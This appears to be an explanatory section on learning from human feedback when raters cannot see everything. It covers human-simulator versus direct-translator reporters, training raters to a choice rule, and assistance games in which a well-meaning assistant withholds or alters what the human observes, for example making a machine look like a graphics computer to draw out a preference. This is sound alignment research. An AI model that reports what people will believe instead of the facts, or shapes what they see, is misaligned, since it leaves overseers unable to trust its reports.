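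Training on questions and answers can produce two kinds of reporter. A direct translator answers from the information the AI system holds, and a human simulator answers with what a person would conclude from the camera footage. Both give the same answers whenever the person is right. If the person is wrong and grades the answers by their own belief, they reward the simulator and penalise the translator.

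In the feature model, the direct translator's answers correspond to the true strengths, f(ξ), and the human simulator's answers correspond to the perceived strengths, f_obs(o). Lang and Forré's method needs both, so a model that predicts what a human would believe is useful as long as the trainers know that its output is a prediction of the human's belief and not a report of the facts.

An honest agent might also struggle to translate what it knows into the human's terms. Suppose CUDA runs small jobs correctly but crashes on large ones. The agent might represent this as a set of library versions and memory limits, none of which means "CUDA is installed". The human may never have decided whether this counts as a success, so the agent has to work out what the human values as well as what is true.

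Lang and Forré propose a test for part of this problem. Researchers would train a sparse autoencoder on a capable model that sees everything. The autoencoder breaks the model's activations down into features that people can often interpret. Researchers would then apply the autoencoder to the same model while the model takes the point of view of a human evaluator. If the features still make sense and match what the evaluator believes, a single linear translation may work for both the facts and the belief.

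### Teaching raters to follow the model

Trainers could also try to make the raters fit the assumed model. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tested this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), using a simple game in which a vehicle crosses a grid, collecting coins and avoiding obstacles. They taught participants what everything in the game was worth, then asked them to compare pairs of paths.

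The researchers wanted some participants to compare paths by total reward, the standard model in RLHF, and others to compare them by regret, which measures how far each decision fell short of the best one available. A path that starts well and stops early can have a low total reward but no regret. The researchers tried three ways of influencing the participants.

| Method | Effect on people's choices |
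|---|---|
| Showing the total reward or regret of each path | Choices moved towards the intended model in both cases |
| Teaching people to calculate it themselves | Choices moved towards the intended model in both cases |
| Rewording the question | Significant effects only for some models and settings |

Only the last two are practical, because trainers who could display the true reward wouldn't need to learn it. Choices that fit the model better did not always lead to a better reward function. When people were trained to compare paths by regret, the learned rewards led to near-optimal behaviour more often than those from an untrained group, but training people to compare total rewards gave comparatively poor results.

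In another experiment, participants learned a rule in one game and then tried to use it in another. Only the total-reward rule carried over. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that learning the regret rule, which is harder, and then a new game tired people, and the participants who learned it did report more trouble concentrating.

The participants saw complete paths, so the study concerned the choice rule, not beliefs about hidden events. But trainers might set the belief in a similar way. In the NumPy task, they could tell raters to treat every log that ends after Python as a quiet success. If the raters comply, d is 1 and they value the log at 6. The learner can then infer the true bonus of 5 without measuring anyone's trust. Raters must follow the instruction consistently, even if they don't believe it. The trainers must also use belief-aware learning, since a naive learner would learn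 from the same ratings to stop after Python.

### When a well-meaning assistant hides something

Emmons and colleagues show that even an agent with good intentions may not give the human more information, though doing so seems a natural remedy for all these problems. In their partially observable assistance games, the human and the assistant share a goal. An action by the assistant interferes with the human's observation if another action would have the same effect on the world and the immediate reward but give the human more information. They identify three reasons why even an ideal assistant might choose the less informative action.

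An assistant may hide information **to pass on what it knows**. The assistant described earlier removes incompatible CUDA versions from a list because it can't tell the human directly which ones will work. If it could send messages freely, it would not need to hide anything. A human who knows the assistant's policy learns more from the shortened list than from the full one, because they can infer that every remaining version is compatible. Emmons and colleagues prove that there is always a best pair of policies in which the assistant's policy as a whole does not withhold information in this sense.

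An assistant may change what the human sees **to learn what the human wants**. Suppose a human must choose between two computers, both built for ordinary processors. The human cares a great deal whether a machine is built for graphics cards, but the assistant doesn't know which kind they prefer. If it makes one of the two look like a graphics machine, the human's choice reveals their preference, which the assistant can use to schedule later jobs. The assistant doesn't have this reason if the human can tell it what they prefer.

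**To make a decision easier.** A human has to choose between two settings for a command. The worse one is worth 0, and the better one is worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. A long manual tells the human which setting is better and by how much, while a short summary tells them only which is better. Suppose the human follows the sigmoid rule with β = 1. With the summary, they compare an expected value of 4 with 0, and their average result is

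4 · σ(4) = 3.93

With the manual, they sometimes compare 7 with 0 and sometimes 1 with 0, so their average result is

½ · 7 · σ(7) + ½ · 1 · σ(1) = 3.86

The human makes many more mistakes when they know that the difference is small, so the assistant does slightly better by showing the summary. If the human never made mistakes, they would lose nothing by reading the manual.

A missing line in a log is therefore not always a sign of bad intentions. To interpret the omission, the human has to predict what the assistant will leave out, and the assistant has to predict how the human will interpret what they see. Assistance games therefore still require modelling beliefs. Finding the best pair of policies is NEXP-hard in general, which rules out exact solutions for large tasks.

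### What each alternative assumes and when it is cheaper

| Alternative | Assumption about the human's belief | When it costs less than modelling the belief |
|---|---|---|
| Rating after the outcome | The outcome corrects any mistaken belief that matters | A quick test reveals what the agent did, or a simulator has access to the facts |
| A few full-information ratings | People judge correctly when they see the full run | The trainers already have complete records, and experts can read them quickly |
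| Asking the agent | The human can check enough answers to make lying unprofitable | The record can settle the question |
| Training raters | Raters will apply the assumed belief or choice rule consistently | The rule is simple and the same raters do many similar tasks |
| Assistance games | The human knows the assistant's policy, or the assistant can predict how they will read what they see | The task is small enough to solve, or the two can communicate cheaply |

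The NumPy task can give a rough idea of the costs. Suppose the trainers want to know how much a rater values a quiet installation. They can have the rater compare a fully shown success with an honest stop, or compare a bare log with an honest stop and correct for the rater's trust. As before, dividing by d magnifies any sampling error. With β = 0.2 and a bonus of 5, the trainers need this many bare-log comparisons to match the precision of one full-run comparison:

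| Trust d | Bare-log comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 3.3 |
| 0.1 | 79 |

If a full-run comparison costs ten times as much as a bare-log one, modelling the belief is cheaper at a trust of 0.5 but much more expensive at 0.1. The first row also applies to raters who follow an instruction to treat silence as success.

These figures assume that the trainers already know d. The method described earlier measures it with full-run comparisons, which reveal the bonus by themselves, so the trainers would gain nothing by measuring trust for a single package. They save money only if they can measure it once and apply it to many packages, which requires the rater to trust the agent equally with all of them.
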